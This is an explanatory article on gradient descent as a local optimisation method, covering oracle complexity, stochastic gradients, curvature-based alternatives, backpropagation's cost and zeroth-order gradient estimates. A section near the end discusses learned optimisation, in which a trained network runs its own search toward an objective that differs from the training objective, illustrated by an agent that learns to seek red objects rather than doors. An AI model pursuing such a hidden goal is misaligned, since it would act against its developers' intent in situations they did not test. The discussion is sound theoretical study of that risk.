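# Gradient descent as a local optimisation method: why it needs no model of the objective, and what it guarantees

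## What is gradient descent, and in what sense is it local?

Gradient descent is a method for finding inputs that make a function small. It starts from initial inputs, measures how steeply the function rises or falls as each input changes, moves every input a short way in its downhill direction, and repeats. In machine learning, the inputs are a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model responds to data. The function is the loss, also called the objective, which is a single number that is high when the model does its training task badly. Engineers train almost every large AI model with gradient descent or a close variant.

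The usual notation writes w for the parameters, d for their number and L(w) for the loss. The gradient, ∇L(w), is a list of d slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. A positive slope means that the parameter should come down and a negative slope that it should go up, and one line covers both cases:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

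The arrow means "replace w with". The number η is the step size, or learning rate, which scales the slopes into actual changes.

### A loss with two parameters

Take a model with only two parameters, a and b, and the loss L(a,b) = ½(a² + 10b²). The lowest point is plainly (0, 0), where the loss is zero. The slope for a is a itself and the slope for b is 10b. Start at (10, 1) with η = 0.1:

| Step | (a, b) | Gradient | Loss |
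|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 1) | (10, 10) | 55 |
| 1 | (9, 0) | (9, 0) | 40.5 |
| 2 | (8.1, 0) | (8.1, 0) | 32.8 |
| 3 | (7.29, 0) | (7.29, 0) | 26.6 |

Both parameters are updated by the same rule with the same η, but b reaches zero in one step while a takes 44 steps to fall below 0.1. This is because each step multiplies a by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and b by 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0. (The factor for b is exactly zero only because of the round numbers in this example.) A larger η would move a toward zero faster, but b would then overshoot zero.

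### Why the method counts as local

The first step used only the loss's two slopes at (10, 1), not the position of the minimum. The straight route from (10, 1) to the minimum at (0, 0) runs almost entirely along a, but the step changed a and b by equal amounts, so its direction was about 39 degrees off that route.

The tilted plane 10a + 10b − 55 has the same height and slopes at (10, 1) as the example loss, but it has no minimum because it falls forever. Gradient descent would still take the same first step from that point, because the step depends on the loss only through its slopes there.

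A slope also predicts changes in the loss accurately only near the point where it is measured. On the plane, the move to (9, 0) lowers the loss by 20. On the real loss, the same move lowers it by 14.5, because the surface flattens on the way down. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by 2 on the plane and by 1.945 on the real surface. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) state in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that the negative gradient points in the direction of steepest descent within some sufficiently small neighbourhood of the current point.

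"Local search" also has an older meaning in computer science, which is easy to confuse with this one. In the travelling-salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, a local search takes one tour, tries small rearrangements of it, and moves to a shorter tour if it finds one. It doesn't use slopes, and a set of separate tours has none. On the two-parameter loss, a local search that could change one parameter by 1 at a time would evaluate the four neighbours of (10, 1), get losses of 45.5, 65.5, 50 and 70, and move to the best of them, (9, 1). Gradient descent computes the two slopes at the current point and changes both parameters together, reaching a loss of 40.5 without evaluating any neighbours.

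A local search that tries moving each of d parameters up or down has 2d neighbours to check before each move, which is impractical when d is in the billions. Gradient descent uses the slope in each parameter instead, and for a neural network, backpropagation computes all d slopes in one backward pass. The two kinds of method are still related, and Fearnley and colleagues class gradient descent as a special case of "continuous local search".

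### Words for the shape of a loss

A stationary point is a point where every slope is zero, such as (0, 0) in the example. The update there subtracts zero, so gradient descent does not move, whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point.

The kinds are easiest to see with one parameter. The loss L(w) = w⁴/4 − w³/3 − w² has slope w(w + 1)(w − 2), which is zero at −1, 0 and 2:

- At w = −1 the loss is about −0.42, lower than at any point nearby. This is a local minimum.
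- At w = 2 it is about −2.67, the lowest value anywhere, which makes this the global minimum.
- At w = 0 the loss is lower on both sides, so this is a local maximum.

Gradient descent with a small step size, started at 0.5, converges to the global minimum at 2. Started at −0.5, it converges to the local minimum at −1, because the slopes around −1 don't indicate that there is a deeper minimum at 2.

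A loss with two or more parameters can also have saddle points, which are stationary points from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The loss ½(a² − b²) has one at (0, 0), where it rises along a and falls along b. Fearnley and colleagues note that gradient descent on an unbounded domain can at best find a stationary point, which might be a saddle or even a maximum.

A convex loss removes much of this trouble, because every local minimum of a convex function is also global. A function is convex, or roughly "bowl-shaped", if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The two-parameter example is convex, but the one-parameter loss with two valleys is not. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* that classical theory concentrated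 on convex problems, while the most notable successes of machine learning have come on non-convex ones.

The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as that parameter or another changes. In the two-parameter example, the diagonal entries are 1 and 10 and the others are zero, because changing a does not affect the slope for b. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions, here 1 and 10. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, here 10. The saddle above has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and gradient descent can escape it along the direction with the negative eigenvalue.

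### Estimating the gradient from a batch

The loss of a real model is an average over n training examples, L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The exact gradient is therefore an average of n gradients, so each step of plain gradient descent requires a pass through all the data.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids this. At each step it draws a small random batch of examples and uses the average of their gradients in place of ∇L(w). In the simplest version, the batch is a single example. The estimate is noisy, so an individual step may raise the full loss, but on average over the random draws the estimate equals the true gradient.

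Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give a simple argument for using SGD instead of full-gradient steps. Suppose a training set consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Both sets have the same minimiser, but each full-gradient step on the larger set takes ten times as much computation with no benefit. An SGD step takes the same amount of computation on either set. Real datasets rarely contain exact copies, but large ones contain a lot of near-repetition.

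The noise becomes a problem late in training. Suppose there are two examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², so that the average loss is lowest at w = 0. At w = −10 the two slopes are −11 and −9, so SGD moves w toward the minimum whichever example it draws. At w = 0.5 they are −0.5 and 1.5, so half the draws push w away from the minimum. Bottou and colleagues, who take their version of this illustration from Dimitri Bertsekas, call the range where the slopes have opposite signs a "region of confusion".

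Their experiment shows the same pattern. They ran SGD and L-BFGS, a full-gradient method that also estimates curvature, on a two-class text classification problem and counted how many times each processed a training example. SGD was far ahead early on but slowed drastically after one or two passes through the data. They note that they had to try several step sizes to get this performance from SGD, and that L-BFGS would have reached a lower training error over a longer run.

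For well-behaved convex losses, they also compare the total work needed to come within a tolerance ε of the minimum. This work grows as n log(1/ε) for the full gradient and as 1/ε, regardless of n, for SGD. With a billion examples and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the full gradient needs roughly seven billion gradient evaluations and SGD needs a thousand.

Language models are at the far end of this scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a model with about 35 billion parameters. Its first and longest training stage ran for 1.1 million steps, each on a batch of 19.9 million tokens (words and word fragments), or about 22 trillion tokens altogether. Computing one exact gradient over that much text would have taken about as much computation as the whole run, and would have allowed only a single step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*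 (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports batches of 100.6 million tokens and 45 trillion tokens in total, or around 450,000 steps. Both teams used modified versions of the basic update, but they still based each step on a gradient estimated from a batch.

The loss changes over the course of training. Pretraining, the long first stage, minimises the model's error in predicting the next token in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning usually minimises the same kind of error on a much smaller set of demonstrations of the behaviour the developers want. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, the average score a grader gives the model's own attempts at a task, which is the same as minimising its negative.

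### Where the method came from

Augustin-Louis Cauchy published the gradient method in October 1847. According to *Cauchy and the Gradient Method* (Lemaréchal, 2012), he wanted to compute the orbit of a heavenly body from a system of equations in six unknowns, and the standard technique of eliminating unknowns one by one led to unmanageable expressions. He proposed instead to minimise the sum of the squared equations, a function that is never negative and is zero exactly where all the equations hold. He justified his method with the tilted-plane approximation used above, in which a small step downhill reduces the function by about the step size times the sum of the squared slopes. Though usually rigorous, he merely asserted that the values would converge to a minimum and promised a further paper, which Lemaréchal believes never appeared.

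The stochastic version of gradient descent grew out of statistics. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) considered an experimenter who can set a level x, such as a dose, and observe a noisy response. The experimenter wants to find the level at which the average response equals a target, but doesn't know how the average response depends on x. Their rule changes x after every observation, by an amount proportional to the gap between the target and the observed response. For example, if the target is for half of all subjects to respond, the next dose is lower after a subject responds and higher after a subject doesn't.

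The moves must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. The sum of that series is infinite, so x can travel any distance, but the sum of its squares is finite, so the accumulated noise stays limited. Under these conditions, and some restrictions on the response, Robbins and Monro proved that x converges to the right level. Replacing the response with a noisy slope and the target with zero turns their rule into SGD. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the Robbins-Monro rule and SGD as one algorithm, which can be seen as either root-finding or optimisation.

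Training neural networks with intermediate layers also required an efficient way to compute the slopes. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) brought backpropagation to wide attention in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently. In one demonstration, a network with two intermediate units learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs. The update was Cauchy's, with a momentum term that carried over part of the previous step. They conceded that methods using second derivatives converge faster, but preferred gradient descent because it was much simpler and suited parallel hardware. In the experiments they reported, they added up the slopes over every training case before changing any weight, but they noted that updating after each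 case would save memory.

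## Why does it need no explicit model of the objective?

"A model of the objective" can mean at least three things:

- A map of the whole loss, such as a formula that someone can solve for its lowest point.
- A surrogate, which is an approximation that a method fits to its past evaluations of the loss. Bayesian optimisation works this way.
- A represented goal, which a system uses to predict where its actions lead and to choose between plans.

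Gradient descent has none of them, and each update starts again from new slopes.

### What the method receives

Optimisation theorists describe this restriction with a framework from a 1983 book by the Soviet mathematicians Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin. A method submits a point to a subroutine, called an oracle, and receives information about the function at that point, but has no access to the function's formula. A first-order oracle returns the value L(w) and the gradient ∇L(w), while a zeroth-order oracle returns only the value. *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026), a paper on the limits of convex optimisation, still uses the first-order version.

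If an algorithm may know a function's formula in advance, it makes little sense to ask how many steps the function takes to minimise. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give the example of the function ‖x − a‖² and an algorithm that always outputs the point a. The algorithm solves this problem in zero steps but is useless for almost any other. Theorists therefore fix a class of functions and count the oracle calls that a method needs on the worst of them.

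The oracle's answers must also be local. The lecture notes *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (Nemirovski, 1994) define an oracle as local if it gives the same answer at a point for any two functions that agree throughout some neighbourhood of that point. The answer therefore can't contain anything about a distant minimum. Nemirovski's definition of a method lets each new point depend on all the earlier answers, but gradient descent chooses its next point using only the current point and the latest gradient. It doesn't use the value of the loss.

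Local information can still be enough to approximate a function's global minimum if the function belongs to a suitable class, such as convex functions. Nemirovski gives the example of a convex function on a line segment, with values between 0 and V. If the slope at the midpoint is positive, convexity implies that no point further right is lower, so a method can discard the right half. If the slope is negative, it can discard the left half. Repeating this about log₂(V/ε) times is enough to find a point where the function's value is within ε of the minimum. For V = 1 and ε = 0.001, that takes about ten repetitions.

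Local information about a function is nearly worthless without strong enough assumptions about the function. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, considers functions of d parameters, each between 0 and 1, and assumes only that the value changes by at most K times the largest change in any parameter. In the worst case, a deterministic method that sees only function values needs at least (K/2ε)^d evaluations, with K/2ε rounded down, to get within ε of the minimum. With K = 1, ε = 0.05 and ten parameters, that is ten billion evaluations. The number still grows exponentially with d if the method also sees gradients. So gradient descent can work without an explicit model of the objective only because the losses it is used on in practice are much better behaved than the worst functions in this class.

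### A linear model that lasts for one step

The gradient does provide a very limited model. Near the current point w_t, the loss is approximately

L(w_t) + ⟨∇L(w_t), w − w_t⟩

where the angle brackets mean "multiply each slope by the change in its parameter, and add up the results". This is the tilted plane from the previous section, and minimising it alone would send the parameters off to infinity. The remedy is to add a proximity term, a penalty that grows with the squared distance from w_t:

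w_{t+1} = the w that minimises ⟨∇L(w_t), w − w_t⟩ + ‖w − w_t‖²/(2η)

The constant L(w_t) doesn't affect where the minimum is. Setting the derivative to zero gives ∇L(w_t) + (w − w_t)/η = 0, and rearranging gives w = w_t − η∇L(w_t), which is the gradient descent update. Chewi uses a more general form of this problem, with an extra term for any part of the loss that isn't smooth.

For the two-parameter loss at (10, 1) with η = 0.1, the expression to minimise is

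10(a − 10) + 10(b − 1) + 5(a − 10)² + 5(b − 1)²

The expression has its minimum at (9, 0), the same point the update reached before. It equals −10 there, while the real loss fell by 14.5.

It is no accident that the real fall was larger. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and for such a loss

L(w) ≤ L(w_t) + ⟨∇L(w_t), w − w_t⟩ + (β/2)‖w − w_t‖²

When η is at most 1/β, the proximity term is at least as large as the last term here, so the linear model plus the penalty is never less than the loss. Minimising that sum therefore lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L(w_t)‖². Chewi calls this result the descent lemma. In the example, β is 10, η is 0.1 and the squared length of the gradient is 200, so the loss falls by at least 0.05 × 200 = 10.

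Gasnikov and colleagues count this upper bound as one kind of "objective-function model", so "no model" is slightly too strong. The bound consists of the slopes at one point and a single number, β, that limits how fast slopes can change. Gradient descent discards the slopes after the step. (Adam and Muon, the variants that train many of the largest models, do keep running averages of past gradients.)

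### What other methods store

Newton's method replaces the tilted plane with a curved surface. It computes the Hessian H as well as the gradient, builds the quadratic function that matches the loss's value, slopes and curvatures at w_t, and jumps to that function's stationary point:

w ← w − H⁻¹∇L(w)

On the two-parameter loss, this divides the slope for a by 1 and the slope for b by 10. The step from (10, 1) is (−10, −1), which lands exactly on the minimum. Gradient descent took 44 steps to get a below 0.1.

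The trouble is the size of H. A model with a billion parameters has a billion slopes but 10¹⁸ second derivatives. At four bytes each, the gradient takes up 4 gigabytes and the full Hessian 4 million terabytes, or half that if the software exploits the matrix's symmetry. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, a full gradient takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the function, up to a constant factor, whereas standard methods for the full Hessian take about d times as much. They add that multiplying the Hessian by one chosen direction takes as little computation as a gradient, so a method can use some curvature without storing the matrix. L-BFGS, the full-gradient method in the text classification experiment, instead estimates curvature from a few recent steps and the changes in gradient along them.

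A better model of the curvature doesn't always give a better step. For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴/4 − w³/3 − w² has two valleys separated by a local maximum at 0. At w = 0.2, the slope is −0.432 and the second derivative is −2.28, so Newton's method moves to 0.2 − 0.19 = 0.01, almost on top of the maximum. Gradient descent moves right, toward the global minimum at 2.

Trust-region methods correct this by minimising the quadratic model only within a set distance of the current point, then comparing the predicted fall in the objective with the actual fall. With a distance limit of 0.5, the model is lowest at 0.7 within that range. The predicted fall is 0.501 and the actual fall is 0.502, so the method would probably raise the limit for its next step.

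Unlike gradient descent, Bayesian optimisation keeps a model of the loss over the whole search region. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown loss as a random function whose values at nearby points tend to be similar. Fitted to the evaluations so far, it gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty for every point in the region. The method then evaluates the real loss at a point where the predicted loss is low or the uncertainty is high, and refits the model.

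| Method | Model of the loss | What it stores | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Linear, around one point | d slopes | Discards the model |
| Newton's method | Quadratic, around one point | d slopes and d² second derivatives | Discards the model |
| Trust region | Usually quadratic, within a set distance | As for Newton, or an approximation, plus the distance | Keeps and adjusts the distance |
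| Gaussian-process surrogate | A prediction for the whole search region | All n points tried, their losses, and an n × n matrix | Keeps everything and adds to it |

A surrogate makes sense when evaluations are scarce. Abram Demski observes in *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay on kinds of optimisation, that it can be worth planning which test points would be most informative when each evaluation takes enough resources. This applies to choosing a step size for a neural network, because one evaluation may be an entire training run and there are only a few settings to choose. Training the network itself involves far too many evaluations for a surrogate. For the DeepSeek run of about 450,000 steps, a surrogate with one evaluation per step would need a matrix of 200 billion entries and 450,000 complete copies of the model's parameters.

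### Why noisy slopes are enough

In real training, the oracle returns only a batch estimate of the gradient. The theory allowed for this from early on: Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010) describe Nemirovski and Yudin's oracle as either deterministic or stochastic. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, gives robustness to noisy answers as one of two reasons why this approach regained popularity. (The other is that some of its methods need a number of oracle calls that doesn't grow with the number of parameters.)

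Gradient descent tolerates noise because its update is linear in the gradient. A batch estimate of the gradient is unbiased (right on average), so the average step equals the step the true gradient would produce. Newton's method lacks this property because it divides by an estimated curvature. Suppose the true curvature is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The estimates average to 1, but their reciprocals average to 1.33, so Newton's steps would be a third too long on average.

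Noise still has a cost. Putting the noisy step into the β-smooth bound and averaging over the random draws gives

expected L(w_{t+1}) ≤ L(w_t) − η‖∇L(w_t)‖² + (βη²/2)(‖∇L(w_t)‖² + σ²)

where σ² is the average squared length of the noise. The gain is proportional to η and the penalty to η², so a small enough step always comes out ahead while the gradient is non-zero. At (10, 1) in the example, take noise as large as the gradient itself, with σ² = 200. With η = 0.1 the gain and the penalty are both 20, and the bound guarantees no progress. With η = 0.05 the gain is 10 and the penalty is 5, so the expected loss falls by at least 5.

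Bias is worse than noise because it doesn't average out. If every estimate of the slope for a were too high by 1, gradient descent would settle where the estimated slope, a + 1, is zero, which is at a = −1 instead of 0. Smaller steps would only get it there more slowly.

### What the method still needs

Gradient descent needs the slopes of the loss, and for neural networks, getting them requires a differentiable program whose operations the training software can access. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that backpropagation is impossible if the loss comes from a physical measurement or someone else's simulation package, because there is no graph of operations to work back through. Evolution strategies avoid this requirement by using the losses at randomly perturbed parameters to estimate which direction to move the parameters.

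Gradient descent also needs samples. Developers usually want a low average loss over all the text or images that a model might be given. Nobody has a formula for that distribution, but random draws from it are enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient. If the training data come from a different distribution, the method will minimise the loss on the training distribution instead.

Finally, gradient descent needs a step size that suits the curvature, which can't be determined from a single gradient. The losses ½w² at w = 10 and 50w² at w = 0.1 both have a slope of 10, so one step with η = 0.1 lowers w by 1 in each case. The first loss falls from 50 to 40.5. The second rises from 0.5 to 40.5, because the step overshoots the minimum and lands nine times as far away on the other side. Engineers usually find a workable η by trial and error, as Bottou and colleagues did in their experiment,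 and in effect this supplies a little information about the shape of the loss that the update can't get from the current slopes.

### Is the computation graph a model of the objective?

One could reasonably object to describing the objective as unknown, because the training software has an exact formula for it on the training data. This formula is the computation graph, a complete list of the operations that turn parameters and data into a loss. Bubeck raises the same objection for simpler problems. He calls the oracle restriction "extremely wasteful" for a statistical objective such as the LASSO, a form of linear regression that favours coefficients of zero, because the whole function is known in advance.

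Using the formula can help. Interior-point methods, which solve linear programs and some other convex problems, use the problem's structure as well as local answers from an oracle. Gasnikov and colleagues report that these methods, where they apply, generally outperform the best possible methods that use only an oracle. This doesn't contradict the proven limits on oracle methods, because those limits don't cover methods with extra information.

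A neural network's computation graph gives the loss at any chosen w, but it doesn't show which w has a low loss, and interior-point theory doesn't cover the non-convex losses of deep networks. Backpropagation uses the graph only at the current parameters and passes only the gradient to the update. If a different program replaced the graph but gave the same gradients at every point visited, training would follow the same path.

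Gradient descent's update rule needs no explicit model of the objective, but the training software does need an explicit description of how to compute the loss, or at least the part that depends on the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the grader can be a black box because the software only needs to differentiate the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs.

### The optimiser and the network it produces

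The remaining sense of "model" was a represented goal that guides planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches for options scoring well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", and counts learning algorithms, including gradient descent, as optimisers. This is fair because the training program contains the loss, but it can mislead because gradient descent doesn't plan. It doesn't predict what its next hundred updates will do or compare one route with another. On the loss with two valleys, gradient descent starting from −0.5 settles at −1, while a planner with a map of the loss would accept a short climb over 0 to reach the deeper minimum at 2.

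Demski's *Selection vs Control* helps to explain why training can succeed without planning. It distinguishes selection processes, which try options, get feedback on them and finally output one, from control processes such as a heat-seeking missile, which get only one path through the world. An early mistake by the missile can rule out every good outcome. In selection, the quality of an option doesn't depend on what the process tried before. Demski classes stochastic gradient descent as selection, despite its imperfect feedback. The loss at a given w is the same however training arrived there, so later steps can often make up for a bad one, and only the final network matters.

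Gradient descent needs no explicit model of the objective, but the network it trains might still plan. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser, and they call a trained network a "mesa-optimiser" if it runs its own search with its own objective. That objective can differ from the base optimiser's. In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek red objects instead, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors.

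*Risks from Learned Optimization* argues mainly that a trained network is more likely to do its own search when its tasks are varied. The paper measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training supplies P bits, spread over N situations that each need a different policy, and producing a network that can do x bits of search uses f(x) of them. Each situation then gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. If P is 1,000 and a 20-bit search takes 500 bits to produce, search lowers the total per situation from 100 bits to 70 when there are 10 situations, but raises it from 10 to 25 when there are 100. The paper also argues that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a general path-finding procedure is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. It calls the calculation a toy model and concedes that gradient descent may never reach a search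 procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

The opposing argument is that gradient descent tunes a computation of fixed size, with a set number of layers and limited memory for intermediate results, rather than selecting for short programs. Search makes a program shorter but requires more computation when it runs. That trade-off is good for a human programmer but bad for a network that can only do a fixed amount of computation. Each candidate the network evaluates uses capacity that could have gone into better rules of thumb for picking a good action directly. On this view, training is more likely to produce a large collection of such rules than an explicit search with a simple goal.

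Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. Someone who reserves the word for evaluating many candidates will find less of it in a network than someone who uses it for any general problem-solving. The fixed-budget argument also seems weaker for today's language models than for a network that must answer in one pass. Language models can write out long chains of reasoning first, so their computation is fixed for each token but not for the whole answer. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, when they argued that a system able to save and reuse intermediate results has more room to run a search.

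## How can one step improve billions of parameters at once?

One update can move every parameter in its own direction and by its own amount, and if the moves are small, the total change in the loss is close to the sum of their separate effects. Backpropagation makes this practical because it computes all the slopes with about as much computation as a few evaluations of the loss, however many parameters there are. In the worst case, methods that use only values of the loss are slower by a factor of about d, the number of parameters, but they still work surprisingly well on models that gradient descent has already trained.

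### Backpropagation on two weights

A simple example is a network with one input x and two weights in a row, which computes h = w₁x and then y = w₂h. With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the intermediate value h is 2 and the output y is 6. If the target is 5, the loss ½(y − 5)² is 0.5.

Backpropagation starts at the loss and applies the chain rule to one operation at a time, in reverse order:

- The slope of the loss with respect to y is y − 5 = 1.
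- Since y = w₂h, the slope for w₂ is 1 × h = 2 and the slope for h is 1 × w₂ = 3.
- Since h = w₁x, the slope for w₁ is 3 × x = 3.

The backward pass uses the slope for h to compute the slope for w₁, even though no step changes h directly. If there were more layers before h, the slopes of all their weights would also depend on the slope for h, which the backward pass would compute only once.

With η = 0.01, the update moves w₁ to 1.97 and w₂ to 2.98. The output falls to about 5.87 and the loss to about 0.379. The tilted-plane approximation predicts a fall of 0.01 × (3² + 2²) = 0.13, which would take the loss to 0.37.

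### When the changes add up and when they interfere

The gradient g has one slope for each parameter, g₁, …, g_d. On the tilted plane, a step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η(g₁² + … + g_d²). Every term is a square, so no parameter's contribution cancels another's. If a billion parameters each have a slope of 0.00001 and η is 0.1, each contributes only 10⁻¹¹ to the predicted fall, but together they contribute 0.01.

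With larger steps, the separate effects stop adding up. Here is the loss of the two-weight network, which starts at 0.5, after steps of different sizes:

| η | Only w₁ moves | Only w₂ moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.414 | 0.461 | 0.379 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.925 |

At η = 0.01, changing each weight alone lowers the loss by 0.086 and 0.039, a total of 0.125, and changing both together lowers it by 0.121. At η = 0.2, either change alone still lowers the loss, but the two together raise it well above 0.5. Both changes correct the same error, so together they lower the output too far, from 6 to 3.64.

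The Hessian's off-diagonal entries measure this interference. At the starting point, the curvature is 9 for w₁ alone and 4 for w₂ alone. The off-diagonal entry is 7, so the largest eigenvalue is 13.9, which is the curvature along the direction in which both weights shrink together. On a quadratic loss, a step along a direction of curvature c raises the loss if η is more than 2/c. That limit is 0.22 for w₁ alone, 0.5 for w₂ alone, and 0.14 for the direction in which both shrink.

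Interference can be much stronger with more parameters. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 1,000 parameters, and it is 1 too high. With the same squared loss, every slope is 1. A step with η = 1 would fix the error exactly if only one parameter moved, but it lowers the output by 1,000 if they all move. The right step size for moving them all is 0.001, so that each parameter removes a thousandth of the error.

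The smoothness constant β already accounts for this, because it limits the curvature in every direction, including those that change all the parameters at once. In the 1,000-parameter example, β is 1,000. The descent lemma then guarantees that a step with η = 1/β lowers the objective by at least half the amount calculated from the slopes. Billions of parameters can therefore improve together if the step is small enough for the whole group.

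### What all the slopes cost

Backpropagation is a case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which works on any program made of simple differentiable operations. The backward pass goes through each connection between operations once and does a fixed amount of work there. Gasnikov and colleagues give the example of a function that multiplies n numbers together. For n = 1,000, computing the function takes 999 multiplications. The slope with respect to each number is the product of the other 999, so computing the slopes separately would take about a million multiplications. Reverse mode needs about 3,000 for the function and all its slopes, because it reuses the partial products.

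Computing a function's gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, however many parameters it has. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this result, now called the "cheap gradient principle", to an observation by Phil Wolfe in 1982, which Andreas Griewank developed. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a precise version in 1983. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states their theorem, if a circuit of additions and multiplications computes a polynomial, a circuit at most five times as large can compute all its partial derivatives.

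Other sources give different constants, partly because they count different things. Gasnikov and colleagues give a factor of 3, counting only multiplications and divisions between non-constant quantities. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a limit of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as common. A factor of about 3 makes sense for most neural networks because most of the work in each layer is multiplying its inputs by a matrix of weights. The backward pass does two more multiplications of the same size, one to get the slopes for the weights and one to pass slopes back to the previous layer.

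Forward-mode differentiation starts from one parameter and follows its influence through to the output, so it needs a separate pass for each parameter. Reverse mode needs one pass per output, and a loss has only one output, so a single pass gives the derivatives for all the parameters.

The theorem assumes that each elementary operation has a derivative that takes little computation. But many networks contain operations with kinks, such as max(t, 0), which has no slope at t = 0. Software usually takes the slope there to be 0, and the chain rule can then give a wrong answer. For example, max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software would return 0 at t = 0. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels showed that the computed slopes still match the function along almost all curves, which is enough to prove that SGD converges.

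### The price in memory

The backward pass through the two-weight network needed h = 2, a value from the forward pass. A large network has to keep such values for every layer and every token in the batch, and in the worst case the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on OPT, a family of language models from Meta, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. Fine-tuning took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could run a model with 30 billion parameters but could fine-tune one with only 2.7 billion. The extra memory holds stored intermediate values, the gradient and the running averages that Adam keeps.

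Checkpointing reduces the storage by keeping only some intermediate values and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. In a network of 100 equal layers, the software could keep the output of every tenth layer and recompute ten layers at a time. It would then hold about 20 layers' values at once instead of 100, but would have to do the work of roughly one more forward pass.

### Estimating slopes from values alone

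A method that can't use backpropagation can still estimate slopes by changing the parameters and measuring the loss. The simplest way, finite differences, changes one parameter at a time. In the two-weight network, raising w₁ by 0.001 raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.5030045, which gives an estimated slope of 3.0045. Doing the same for w₂ gives 2.002. This takes three evaluations of the loss, and a network with d parameters needs d + 1. If one evaluation took a second, a single gradient for a billion parameters would take about 32 years.

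A cheaper approach is to nudge all the parameters at once in a random direction z. Comparing the loss at w + εz and w − εz, for a small ε, gives the slope along that direction, g·z. Multiplying z by this number gives an estimate of the whole gradient from only two evaluations:

ĝ = (g·z)z

In the example, g is (3, 2). Suppose each entry of z is 1 or −1 at random. If the two entries have the same sign, the estimate is (5, 5). If they differ, it is (1, −1), which would move w₂ the wrong way. The two cases are equally likely and their average is (3, 2), so the estimate is unbiased.

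The trouble is its length. Let the entries of z be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The Gaussian distribution looks the same from every angle, so we can rotate the axes until g lies along the first one. Then g·z = ‖g‖z₁, and the mean squared length of the estimate is

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² E[z₁²(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)] = ‖g‖²(3 + (d − 1)) = (d + 2)‖g‖²

because the average of z₁⁴ is 3 and the average of each of the other d − 1 products is 1. Putting this estimate into the β-smooth bound gives

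expected L(w_{t+1}) ≤ L(w_t) − η‖g‖² + (βη²/2)(d + 2)‖g‖²

Setting η = 1/(β(d + 2)) gives the largest guaranteed decrease, ‖g‖²/(2β(d + 2)). The exact gradient guarantees ‖g‖²/(2β), which is d + 2 times as much per step. Averaging over n random directions reduces this factor to (d + n + 1)/n, but each step then takes n times as many evaluations, so the total work doesn't decrease.

*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains the gap by noting that, for a model with d parameters, a gradient contains d numbers while a loss value is only one. A d-fold slowdown therefore seems unavoidable in the worst case when training uses only loss values. With a billion parameters, such a slowdown would make this kind of training impractical.

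### Why the number of parameters can be misleading

The factor d + 2 assumes that the loss curves as sharply as β in every direction. For a loss that is roughly quadratic over the length of the step, the average penalty for a Gaussian z is actually

(η²/2)(‖g‖² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg)

where H is the Hessian and tr(H), its trace, is the sum of its eigenvalues. If none of the eigenvalues is negative and the largest is β, the penalty is at most (βη²/2)(r + 2)‖g‖², where

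r = tr(H)/β

This ratio, r, is the Hessian's effective rank. It equals d if the loss curves equally in all directions and 1 if it curves in only one. The slowdown is r + 2 instead of d + 2.

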